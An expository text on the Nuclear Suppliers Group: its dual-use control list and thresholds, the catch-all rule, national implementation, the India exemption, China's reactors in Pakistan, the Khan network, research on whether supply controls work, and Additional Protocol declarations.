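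There are good reasons for the looser rule. If safeguards were a condition for buying machine tools, countries outside the NPT would lose a lot of ordinary industrial trade. Inspectors would also gain little, because IAEA accounting follows nuclear material and a milling machine contains none.

Reitmann describes Part 2 as criteria for assessing risk rather than conditions of supply. That is right about safeguards, but under paragraph 6 the supplier is to obtain two things before it authorises a sale: a statement from the end-user of what the item is for and where it will be, and an explicit assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. Covering replicas matters because a skilled workshop can take a machine apart and copy it.

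Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines requires members to get an assurance from the buyer's government. Paragraph 6 of Part 2 does not specify who must give the assurance and leaves its form to national law and practice, so a company's own signature may be enough. The paragraph also does not require anyone to visit the stated address afterwards.

Under paragraph 7, if the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should first get an assurance that nobody will send the item or a replica to a third country without the supplier's consent. For countries that do adhere, suppliers rely on those countries' own licensing. That trust may sometimes be misplaced, because the group does not verify declarations of adherence from governments outside it.

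### How the list is built

The annex has six categories: industrial equipment, materials, uranium isotope separation equipment, heavy water production equipment, test and measurement equipment for developing nuclear explosives, and components for nuclear explosives. Within each category, the letter A stands for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. For example, machines that wind fibres into tubes are item 3.B.4 because they are production equipment (B) in the isotope separation category (3).

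The last two categories concern the bomb itself, which the Trigger List does not cover. They include certain detonators, and cameras that can record more than 225,000 frames per second, which weapon designers can use to study explosive tests.

Approval to export a listed machine also covers the minimum software and technical information that the buyer needs to install, run and repair it. The information needed to manufacture the machine requires separate approval.

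The Trigger List is illustrative, but the dual-use list is "definitive", according to the group's history, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026. An item that narrowly misses an entry is not on the list, although paragraph 8 lets an individual government apply the rules to other significant items. The history also says that the entries cover only "significant" and "controllable" goods, but it doesn't define either word. "Significant" presumably refers to the aim in paragraph 1 of controlling goods that could make a major contribution to one of the forbidden activities. "Controllable" seems to mean that an officer can recognise the item from its specifications and that controlling it would not disrupt too much ordinary trade.

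The entries support this reading, because several of their numbers match the size of a centrifuge rotor. In the July 2023 text, the entries for composite tubes, rotor-forming mandrels, fibre-winding machines and the tools that form rotor bellows all use a diameter range of 75 to 650 millimetres. A carbon-fibre golf shaft or fishing rod is much narrower, so it is not listed. Maraging steel is listed only if it can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals, and pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every direction are exempt.

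Other exemptions cover common civilian products, such as robots for spraying car paint, magnets for hospital scanners, and machine tools that can make only gears or crankshafts. Emeralds, which are a beryllium mineral, are exempt from the control on beryllium metal. A few entries have no threshold. Chlorine trifluoride, a very reactive chemical, is controlled in every form and quantity.

Nearly everything that Albright described Iraq buying for its centrifuges, from the maraging steel to the balancing machine, is now on the control list. Exporters can still sell listed goods, but they must apply for a licence, so an officer sees the order before the goods leave.

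### A frequency changer on either side of the line

A frequency changer, also called a converter or inverter, takes electricity from the mains and supplies it to a motor at a different frequency, which sets the motor's speed. In a two-pole motor, the magnetic field turns once per cycle, so mains power at 50 hertz (cycles per second) gives at most 3,000 revolutions per minute, while 600 hertz gives 36,000. Factories use frequency changers to run pumps, fans and cutting tools at the right speed. An enrichment plant needs them because its rotors must spin very fast at a steady rate.

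Item 3.A.1 in the July 2023 text covers frequency changers and generators that can drive a motor and meet all three of these conditions:

- a multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more;
- an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2 percent.

The power condition excludes very little, since forty volt-amperes is about what a laptop charger supplies. The frequency condition accounts for most of the exclusions. The control condition then excludes cheaper high-speed models by requiring the drive to hold its frequency to within less than 0.2 percent, which is 1.2 hertz at 600 hertz.

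The table applies these conditions to four hypothetical three-phase drives, each with an output of 5,000 volt-amperes.

| Drive | Top frequency | Frequency control | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-pump drive | 400 Hz | 0.1% | No, the frequency is too low |
| Basic high-speed drive | 1,000 Hz | 0.5% | No, the control is too loose |
| Precision drive for a cutting tool | 1,000 Hz | 0.1% | **Yes** |
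| The same precision drive with a software cap | 590 Hz | 0.1% | No, if the government accepts the cap |

The capped drive is the hard case because its hardware is identical to the listed model's. A note to the entry leaves the decision to the government, which must consider both hardware and software limits. The government would find it hard to accept a cap that the customer could switch off from the control panel. If it accepts the cap, the maker can export the drive without a licence but would need one to email the unlocking code, because item 3.D.2 covers any software or code specially designed to release the extra performance.

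A frequency changer can also be subject to the stricter rules of Part 1 if it is especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges. One meant for a machine tool or a household appliance is controlled only if it would meet the three conditions once removed. If it ships inside the machine, it must also be the main element of the purchase, which governments judge by its quantity, its value and the know-how involved. Without this rule, exporters might need a nuclear licence for a whole machine because of one part.

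Suppose two customers in the same country order the listed precision drive. A workshop that drills circuit boards wants four, names its factory as the location and already owns drilling machines that need them. A trading company with no factory wants 400 and describes the use as "industrial". Factors (a) and (b) don't distinguish the orders, because the drive and the country's treaty commitments are the same in both. Factor (c) does, because the trading company has not shown a use that calls for 400 drives. The officer could approve the workshop's order and ask the trading company who the real end-user is.

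### How a threshold changes: turboexpanders

In a turboexpander, compressed gas expands through a small turbine and becomes much colder. One method of making heavy water starts by distilling liquid hydrogen, which exists only at very low temperatures, and a large turboexpander can provide the cooling. Gas companies use similar machines for ordinary purposes, so item 4.A.3 needs thresholds to distinguish those machines from ones suited to making heavy water.

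In the July 2023 text, the entry covered turboexpanders designed for an outlet temperature of 35 kelvin (minus 238 degrees Celsius) or less and a throughput of at least 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen per hour. At their 2025 meeting in Cape Town, members lowered the range of outlet temperatures and added helium. According to the group's slides, the temperatures were changed to better match those at which the machines operate.

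The old entry probably set the temperature too high. The same July 2023 list covers hydrogen distillation columns that work at between 15 and 35 kelvin. Gas that cools a column has to be colder than the column, so a turbine with an outlet at 35 kelvin would be of little use. The old wording also did not mention helium machines. Helium stays gaseous at lower temperatures than hydrogen and can cool it indirectly, so a buyer could have built the cooling system around a helium machine.

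The revision therefore removed some hydrogen machines at the warmer end of the temperature range, where the control had little value, and added helium machines, which buyers could have used as an uncontrolled alternative.

Such changes begin when the Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenary meetings, sends questions to a Technical Experts Group set up in 2013. According to the history the IAEA circulated, these may include whether to add or delete entries, whether a technical value is out of date, and whether the lists account for new technology. The experts make recommendations, and the members decide by consensus. A full review of both lists between 2010 and 2013 led to 54 amendments. Deleted entries leave gaps in the numbering; 4.B.1, for instance, has been empty since June 2017.

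New values take time to reach exporters. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the European Commission announced an update in September 2026 to align the EU's list with decisions the suppliers' group and two similar bodies had made in 2025. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export-software company AEB. That delay matters little for a technology that changes slowly, such as hydrogen distillation, but it would matter more for goods whose performance improves every year.

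### The catch-all rule

Some useful goods will fall below any technical threshold the experts choose. In 2004, at a meeting in Gothenburg, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all rule, which is now paragraph 5 of its guidelines. Under this rule, governments should ensure that their laws require a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended even partly for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. Because the rule has no list or technical threshold, it can apply to a 400-hertz drive, a length of pipe or an office computer.

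The paragraph doesn't specify who must know about the intended use or how sure they must be. Each government settles that in its own law. The Czech Republic, for example, requires an authorisation when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that an unlisted item is for one of the weapons-related uses in the EU's dual-use regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). This threshold is low, but it still depends on someone at the exporting company becoming suspicious.

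The catch-all rule is also narrower than the basic principle, because it covers nuclear explosive activity but not unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT is building an enrichment plant, refuses inspection and says the plant will make only reactor fuel. A supplier should refuse to sell it a listed 1,000-hertz drive because the plant is unsafeguarded, regardless of its purpose. Paragraph 5 requires a licence for an unlisted 590-hertz drive only if something connects the plant to a bomb.

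The phrase "in connection with" leaves room for an official to argue that an enrichment plant hidden from inspectors is itself such a connection. That argument is much weaker when the state builds the plant openly and has never accepted safeguards on it. A government can go further than the group's minimum, through its own law or the discretion in paragraph 8, but a competitor's government might not do the same.

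The omission is awkward because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. One plausible reason for it is that the rule would otherwise be too broad. If the catch-all covered every unsafeguarded reactor, an exporter might need a licence to sell cement or cable for a power station in a country that had never joined the NPT.

### Buying just below the line

Thresholds make the rules predictable. An exporter can compare a data sheet with the entry and know within minutes whether a sale needs a licence, without having to assess the customer. A competitor in another member country should get the same answer. But the annex is public, so a buyer who wants to avoid attention can also look up the thresholds.

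A 590-hertz drive turns a motor less than 2 percent slower than a 600-hertz drive. An engineer may be able to make up the difference by adjusting the design or using more machines. But the 590-hertz drive falls below the control list's threshold, so an officer never sees the order. If the threshold were lowered, buyers could order drives just below the new one. At 400 hertz, the entry would also start to cover power supplies for aircraft, many of which use that frequency, and officers would spend much of their time on harmless sales.

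The drafters anticipated some ways of getting round the list's numerical limits. The strength limit for maraging steel applies to the strength the steel can reach before or after heat treatment, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by ordering soft steel and hardening it later. The list covers second-hand goods as well as new ones. A lathe is generally listed if its positioning accuracy is better than 6 micrometres, and a maker may establish the figure for a model by averaging tests of five machines. If an unlisted lathe has a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better, its builder should have to confirm the figure every eighteen months. These provisions do not cover goods that really do fall short of the limits but are still good enough for nuclear use.

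The catch-all rule can cover unlisted goods, but only if someone knows what the buyer intends. Exporters must always apply for a license to export listed items, but they apply for unlisted ones only if they become suspicious or a government warns them. A supplier of unlisted electrical equipment would have found nothing odd in an order from Iraq's supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya, so a catch-all law would probably not have stopped the sale.

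The rule also puts cautious exporters at a disadvantage, because a company that asks questions may lose the order to one that does not. Paragraph 5 encourages members to share information about catch-all refusals, but this helps only after one member has recognised the problem.

The list is more dependable than the catch-all rule, and it also supplies some of the knowledge on which the rule depends. If a trading company applies for 400 listed drives and is refused because it cannot name a factory, the refusal goes on its record. If the same company later orders unlisted 590-hertz models, an exporter or officer who knows about the refusal has reason to be suspicious. A buyer who stays below every threshold from the first order, and uses a new company name each time, leaves no such record.

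## How non-binding guidelines become national law, and where they fail

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines bind exporters only through national law, so the system depends on 48 governments applying them in roughly the same way and on buyers having few good suppliers outside the group.

### From the plenary to the customs post

The revised turboexpander entry took nearly sixteen months to become law in the European Union. Nuclear Suppliers Group members agreed on it by consensus in July 2025, the IAEA published it in April 2026, and the EU's update took effect in November 2026. A member that acted on the group's yearly website notice could have controlled helium turboexpanders more than a year before the EU did.

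The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopts its guidelines by consensus, which makes agreement harder because any of the 48 governments can block a rule. Consensus probably helps governments put the guidelines into national law, since none has to pass a regulation that it opposed in the plenary.

The United States divides nuclear export controls among three agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy controls nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods. An American company selling a power reactor abroad needs the commission's permission to ship the reactor vessel and the Department of Energy's permission to send the design drawings or train the operators. If the customer also wants a precision lathe from the dual-use list,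 the company applies to the Department of Commerce.

Both nuclear agencies approve some exports in advance. The commission's general licences cover less sensitive equipment and material, depending on the item, the quantity and the destination. The Department of Energy lists countries to which companies may send certain technology without a separate application. For anything else, the exporter needs a specific licence from the commission or a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy.

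American law also treats a reactor differently from the knowledge of how to build one. A company can export a reactor only to a country that has a cooperation agreement with the United States under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, but it doesn't need such an agreement to share reactor technology. An American firm with the Department of Energy's authorisation could therefore work on a reactor design with a foreign partner before their governments had concluded a section 123 agreement. Part 1 of the suppliers' guidelines, by contrast, applies the same basic conditions to reactors and reactor technology.

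Britain combines the dual-use lists of several international groups and uses the item numbers to show where each entry comes from. Entries numbered 201 to 299 within a category come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Those from 101 to 199 come from a similar group for missile technology, and those from 301 to 399 from one for chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry on frequency changers, 3.A.1, is 3A225 in the British list. An exporter can tell from the number that the item is controlled for nuclear reasons, and can look up the original entry if the British wording is unclear. The EU and the United States use a very similar scheme.

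National adoption can be slow even when the change is small. A US Department of Commerce rule that took effect on 18 August adopted changes the Nuclear Suppliers Group made in June 2019 and June 2022, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2019 changes had waited more than three years. The rule removed an entry on columns used to make heavy water, revised the size limits for two types of equipment, and replaced the outdated unit "atomic mass units" with "u" or "dalton".

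The name of a unit had no bearing on security. But American companies may have kept applying for licences to sell heavy water columns after foreign competitors no longer had to, and the old size limits stayed in American law after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed on new ones. A three-year delay is tolerable for heavy water columns, but it is longer than a generation of AI chips.

### Refusals and the duty to consult

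A buyer whose application fails in one country can try another. When members adopted the dual-use guidelines in 1992, they also agreed to send one another a denial notice whenever they refuse to license a dual-use export. The other members may not approve such a transfer without first consulting the member that refused.

If Germany refuses to license the sale of 400 precision frequency changers to a trading company that cannot name the factory where they will be used, it notifies the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the company places the same order in Japan, the Japanese licensing officer finds the notice and contacts the German authorities, who can explain that the company has no apparent use for the equipment. Without the notice, the officer might see only an ordinary order from a new customer.

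The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this the "no undercut" policy and explains that members share refusals so that others can refuse too. The obligation is weaker than the name suggests, because Japan must consult Germany but does not need its agreement. Japan might approve the sale if the company had since identified a real factory, or if Germany could not share the intelligence behind its refusal. The rule ensures that a government knows about the earlier refusal before it approves a sale.

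The arrangement also lets smaller countries benefit somewhat from the larger ones' intelligence services. A licensing office with a handful of staff can check a name against the notices, even though it cannot investigate every trading company in Dubai or Hong Kong.

A buyer can avoid triggering a notice by splitting its order. If the trading company orders 50 drives from each of eight countries and gives each one a plausible explanation, no country refuses, so none sends a notice. Members do not generally have to report the exports they approve. The group's history, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, describes regular reporting of approved exports only for Trigger List sales to India.

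The notices also go only to members. A government outside the group can declare that it follows the guidelines, but the declaration brings "no rights or privileges". Its officials may apply the same list just as carefully and still not know that another country has just turned down a buyer.

### A group without a staff

The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents, keeps the official record and arranges meetings. The United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany's export licensing office hosts the public website. The chair usually changes every year. Members also meet to exchange information about proliferation and compare how they license exports and enforce the rules.

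Implementing the guidelines through national law costs little, and it lets governments cooperate without giving an international body power over their trade. But nobody audits whether a member's regulations match the lists or whether its officers apply them. Each member decides licence applications on its own, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no penalties for a government that breaks the guidelines. Because the group decides by consensus, a member could also block any collective decision to punish it.

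A company that evades its national export law can therefore be prosecuted, whereas a government that interprets the guidelines too loosely faces complaints from other governments. The disputes over India and Pakistan concerned sales that governments had openly approved, so better customs enforcement would not have prevented them.

### The exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 comprehensive safeguards condition barred India from most nuclear trade. In July 2005, India and the United States announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation that conflicted with this condition. The group discussed the plan for three years. Its members agreed to exempt India on 6 September 2008 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

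The exemption lets members sell Trigger List and dual-use items to India for peaceful use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, if the sale meets all the other guidelines. Members did not require India to join the NPT, give up its weapons or put its military plants under inspection.

They based the decision on several steps and promises by India. India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and negotiated a safeguards agreement for the civilian plants, which the IAEA's board approved. It promised to sign and follow an Additional Protocol, support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, strengthen its export controls, and follow the group's guidelines. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and work towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons.

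These commitments differ greatly in value. Safeguards give inspectors legal rights at the plants they cover, but India chose which plants to include. In its 2006 separation plan, India offered 14 of the 22 power reactors it was operating or building and kept the other eight outside safeguards. The testing moratorium is voluntary, and India could end it. The promise about fissile material has not limited India's production so far, because governments have not concluded such a treaty.

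Critics also objected that the exemption could help India's weapons programme indirectly. India produced little uranium and needed it for both power stations and bombs. If it fuelled its civilian reactors with imported uranium, it could keep more of its own for weapons. Safeguards on the imports would not prevent this, because India would not have to divert any of them.

Supporters could reply that the old policy had not stopped India from building weapons. By 2008 India had tested twice and had been making plutonium for decades. The exemption brought more of its reactors under inspection and gave it a reason to control its own exports, which matters because India can make many of the listed goods itself. That is a reasonable case for dealing with India, but it doesn't show that the group got enough in return. Members gave up their main condition of sale without getting a limit on India's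 production of fissile material.

Members consult regularly about India's exemption, report the Trigger List exports they approve, and can call a meeting if something goes wrong. Another Indian nuclear test would not end the exemption automatically, so each supplier would have to decide whether to stop selling.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan received no such exemption, but it has continued to buy reactors from China since China joined the group in 2004. By then, China had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and had agreed to build another. These projects fitted the guidelines' exception for agreements a government made before adopting them.

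The dispute began when China agreed to add a third and a fourth reactor at the site. China maintained that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan already covered them. The United States and other members disagreed, partly because China had not told them about plans for more reactors when it joined. China built the reactors anyway, and they began operating in 2016 and 2017.

China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each. They use the Hualong One design, which Chinese companies developed in the 2010s. An agreement from before 2004 could have promised future cooperation in general terms but could not have specified this reactor. If a general promise is enough, a government can fit any later project into an old agreement, and the exception has no obvious end. The earlier dispute over Russia's sales to India had shown that the guidelines do not rule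 out that reading.

The relevant date for the Chinese and Russian contracts is when the supplier adopted the guidelines. NTI says the contracts predate the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself, but that cannot be right for the Chashma reactors, because the group dates from 1975 and China signed its first Chashma contract in the early 1990s.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) that China has had regulations on both nuclear and dual-use exports since the 1990s. The ministry calls these controls "stringent", and they may well be for a private company trying to ship centrifuge parts. The problem with the Pakistani reactors was that the state applying the regulations also wanted the sale.

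Pakistan placed the reactors under IAEA safeguards, so China could argue that it had met its treaty obligation under Article III.2. The group's stricter rule concerns Pakistan's other plants, which inspectors do not see. China could also appeal to fairness, because the United States had persuaded the group to relax that rule for India. This made it harder for Washington to insist that China apply the rule strictly to Pakistan.

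### The deadlock over membership

India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Members discussed the applications in Seoul that June but reached no decision, according to a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016). *29th plenary meeting India Pakistan applications remain on NSG docket*, a Pakistani commentary in the Daily Times, described the same stalemate after the June 2019 plenary. India was still collecting declarations of support in June 2026. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported that Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" that month.

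The group's members have never reached a decision on either country, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the group has denied both each time because they are not NPT members. The published criteria are factors that members "should" consider, although the Daily Times claims they bar the two countries outright. They include the ability to supply listed goods, a working export control system, and membership of the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement". Members could decide by consensus to give the treaty factor less weight. The group has worked with governments outside the NPT before, such as France until 1992.

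China has been the most prominent opponent of admitting India to the NSG without a common rule for all countries outside the NPT. Several other governments worry about rewarding a state that never accepted the treaty's obligations. Membership would also be hard to reverse and would give India a veto, which it could use to keep Pakistan out permanently.

India already has most of the commercial benefits of Nuclear Suppliers Group membership, because the 2008 exemption allows members to sell it uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation nevertheless reports that India wants to join to get access to raw nuclear materials. Membership would also give India a say over future rules, access to denial notices and greater international standing.

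India's experience in 2011 shows why having a say over the rules matters. That year, NSG members adopted the current criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which exclude countries outside the NPT. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the decision "basically pushes back the deadline" for considering India's membership. In the same report, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that admitting India would strengthen Pakistan's resolve to make more fissile material.

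The deadlock keeps two nuclear-armed states with growing industries outside the group. Both can adopt its lists, and India has promised to do so. But members cannot share denial notices with them through the group's system, and neither country has agreed to consult before making a sale that a member has refused to make.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network showed how much damage suppliers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group could do. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme that produced material for the country's bombs. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

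The network offered Libya a complete enrichment plant and supplied a bomb design. It divided the work among companies in several countries. A Malaysian firm, Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of centrifuge parts, which the network shipped through Dubai. Scomi later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to the Italian port of Taranto and found the parts on board. Two months later, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme.

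Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group, and neither had a comprehensive law on exporting such goods, so officials there had little legal basis for stopping the shipments even if they had inspected them. The drawings came from Pakistan, also outside the group, so Khan bypassed the guidelines' controls on technology. A Malaysian workshop with good drawings could use general-purpose machines to make parts that a European manufacturer would have needed a licence to export.

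The network also drew on people and companies from four countries that belonged to the group by the time of the sales to Libya. It employed engineers and businessmen from Switzerland and Germany, and companies in South Africa and Turkey made other equipment for it. Control lists gave officials no way to detect a false end-user, and the suppliers' governments took years to connect transactions that looked unrelated.

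The discovery contributed to several reforms in 2004. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, and the suppliers' group adopted its catch-all rule and agreed to hold more seminars and joint activities with outside governments. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. These laws filled gaps that Khan had used, but they still need licensing officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors willing to enforce them.

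### Consensus after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the group, so Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 strained the consensus rule, but the technical work has continued. At its Warsaw meeting that June, the group agreed on changes to its control lists. Members adopted further changes after each of the next three plenaries, as Tropepi reported. Russia, a major exporter of reactors and enriched uranium, could have blocked any of these decisions.

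Political agreement seems to have become harder. The Cape Town plenary of July 2025 was the last before the NPT review conference of May 2026 and marked the group's fiftieth anniversary. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025) has only four paragraphs. It comes closest to mentioning the war when it reports that governments "exchanged perspectives on the current global geopolitical environment". It names no country of concern, whereas the group's 2019 statement called for the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula and cited Security Council resolutions on North Korea.

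The form of the statement also changed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2014) issued a "Public Statement" after its Buenos Aires plenary in June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2025, the chair issued the statement instead, which presumably required less agreement from the other governments. This is weak evidence, because a chair may have other reasons for choosing a short text. But it is consistent with a group that can still agree on technical specifications, such as the temperature of a turboexpander, but has difficulty agreeing on which countries are dangerous.

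If a state expelled inspectors or tested a weapon, Russia or any other member could block the joint response that the guidelines call for.

### Have supply controls slowed weapons programmes?

Iraq's experience in the 1980s suggests that export controls can slow a programme without stopping it. But Iraq is only one case, and war and an embargo ended its efforts before it was clear whether it would have overcome the controls. Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of export controls with evidence from many countries.

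Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian assistance trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels insecure.

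Matthew Kroenig reached a narrower conclusion in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon designs, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Such assistance let them skip difficult stages of design and learn from people who had already solved the problems. He did not find the same effect for ordinary civilian assistance.

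If Kroenig is right, the suppliers' strict conditions on enrichment and reprocessing address most of the danger, and suppliers can sell power reactors with less concern. But if Fuhrmann is right, a reactor sale that meets every condition in Part 1 can still make a weapons programme more likely years later.

Only ten states are known to have built nuclear weapons, so both studies' results about successful programmes rest on very few cases. A government may seek civilian assistance because it already wants a bomb, in which case its ambition explains both the agreement and the later weapons programme. Neither study measures the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own effect. Evidence that help speeds up a programme makes it likely that refusing help slows one down, but a refused buyer may find another supplier or learn to make the equipment itself.

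Lisa Langdon Koch deals more directly with that response in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). She argues that controls have secondary effects even on a determined government, because once it can't buy what it needs openly, it has to rely on smuggling or domestic production, which take longer and cause more technical failures. Pakistan fits this account fairly well. It got its bomb, but Khan's organisation had to assemble its plant from parts bought separately through front companies.

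Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that when many suppliers compete for customers, a buyer can play one off against another to get weaker safeguards or more sensitive technology. She argues that the great powers are best able to prevent this when one of them dominates, and least able when several compete intensely. Her argument would explain why the Nuclear Suppliers Group could tighten its rules so quickly in 1992, just after the Cold War, and why it could not stop China's later sales to Pakistan.

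The evidence that export controls delay nuclear weapons programmes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent them, and it is strongest for controls on enrichment and reprocessing. A delay of several years can still be valuable because it gives intelligence agencies more time to discover a programme, and a new government may decide to abandon it.

### The complaint that the group is a cartel

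Many governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group see it as a cartel of countries that already have nuclear technology. They complain that its members write the rules in private and expect everyone else to follow them, and that the restrictions deny developing countries the benefits of nuclear energy. This complaint has legal weight because Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

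In its history, circulated by the IAEA, the group acknowledges that outsiders had no part in establishing the guidelines. It defends its confidential meetings as a way to let members speak frankly, and says it publishes its decisions afterwards. It set up a working group on transparency in 1996, held its first international seminar for outsiders the next year and opened a website in 2002. In 2025, it held a joint meeting with African governments that were applying the guidelines or considering doing so.

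The group has a stronger answer to the charge that it restricts trade. An ordinary cartel limits production to raise prices, but the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. Its members compete for reactor contracts, seldom refuse NPT parties, and accept the same conditions on their own imports.

But a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never apply because they expect to be turned down. It is also a poor guide to trade in enrichment and reprocessing, where the conditions are strictest and a few countries already have the plants. Even a country that accepts every safeguard may find that no supplier will sell it a centrifuge plant and let it learn how the plant works. Suppliers have a good security reason for this, but it also protects their share of the fuel market.

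The exception for India made the complaint harder to answer. Countries such as Indonesia and Egypt gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, partly in return for access to peaceful technology. India did neither, yet it gained access to much of the same trade. Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no vote on that decision either.

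## What the Additional Protocol requires states to declare

A government with an Additional Protocol in force must report certain export sales to the IAEA after they take place, but it still decides for itself whether to approve any sale. According to VCDNP's *Virtual Report Rollout*, Laura Rockwood, director of the Open Nuclear Network, spoke at the launch of a study of the protocol's two annexes. She emphasised that the annexes exist to give the agency a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities, not to control exports.

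The agency compares the declarations with one another, with its accounts of nuclear material and with outside information. To hide a plant, a state therefore has to give a consistent false account of its research, factories, buildings and trade. Before the protocol, it only had to keep the plant's uranium out of its reports.

### Research, buildings, factories and mines

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) first requires a state to describe research that uses no nuclear material, and to say where it takes place, if the state funds, authorises, controls or commissions it. This applies even to work done abroad. It covers the development of reactors, enrichment, reprocessing and other stages of making and handling nuclear fuel. Engineers can bring a centrifuge to an advanced stage before they put any uranium in it, and material accounting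 cannot detect the work until they do. For private research in which the state has no part, the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain radioactive waste.

Basic science is exempt, as is research on medical, agricultural and some other applications. The IAEA's advisory *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest deciding what counts as basic by asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates, even partly, to developing one of the listed nuclear processes. A state should declare a chemist's measurements of reaction rates if they are meant to help design a reprocessing method, but not similar work meant to recover a medical isotope. Computer simulations also count as declarable research if they help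 develop a listed process.

The guidelines include sample forms from the imaginary state of Ruritania. In one entry, a government laboratory is using two commercially available laser systems to study whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could also enrich uranium. A private sponsor pays for the work, but the project goes in the stricter category because a state laboratory carries it out.

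A state must also supply a map of every nuclear site and describe each building on it, including its use and its contents if they are not obvious. The fictional state of Ruritania, for example, would list its cafeteria and security gates. This requirement would have applied to the building at Tuwaitha where Iraq hid its electromagnetic separators. Iraq could still have lied about the building, but only by making a specific claim that an inspector could check.

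The state draws the boundary of each site, which gives it some room to leave things out. Ruritania's map omits three buildings that once housed uranium research, with a note explaining that the government has sold them to private companies. The IAEA recommends such an explanation whenever a boundary seems to have been redrawn to exclude a building. The agency can also ask about activities outside the boundary that it thinks may be connected with the site.

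Annex I lists fifteen industrial activities that a state must declare wherever they take place. Seven involve making equipment for enriching uranium, such as centrifuge rotor tubes or electromagnetic separators. Four involve making parts and materials for reactors: control rods, zirconium tubes, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. The other four involve making equipment for handling spent fuel, including hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms where operators work by remote control. The state must describe the "scale of operations" at each location, but the protocol does not define that phrase.

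For uranium mines and the mills that concentrate their ore, a state declares the location, operating status and estimated yearly capacity, along with the country's total production. It provides the output of a single mine only if the IAEA asks. It must also declare any location holding more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium that is not yet pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Smaller stores of more than one tonne each count if together they exceed the same limits, so a state cannot avoid declaring material by dividing it among them. The state must also declare exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes, such as ceramics, if they exceed these limits over a year.

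Finally, a state declares its general plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years, but only once the responsible authorities have approved them. The IAEA can then check whether the state's current research and construction fit those plans. For example, an enrichment laboratory would be hard to explain in a country with no plans to make its own fuel.

### The deadlines in Article 3

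Most of this information is due once a year, but exports of listed equipment follow a quarterly schedule.

| Information | First declaration | Later declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Research, buildings, Annex I activities, mines, stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium, ten-year plans | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force | By 15 May, covering the previous calendar year |
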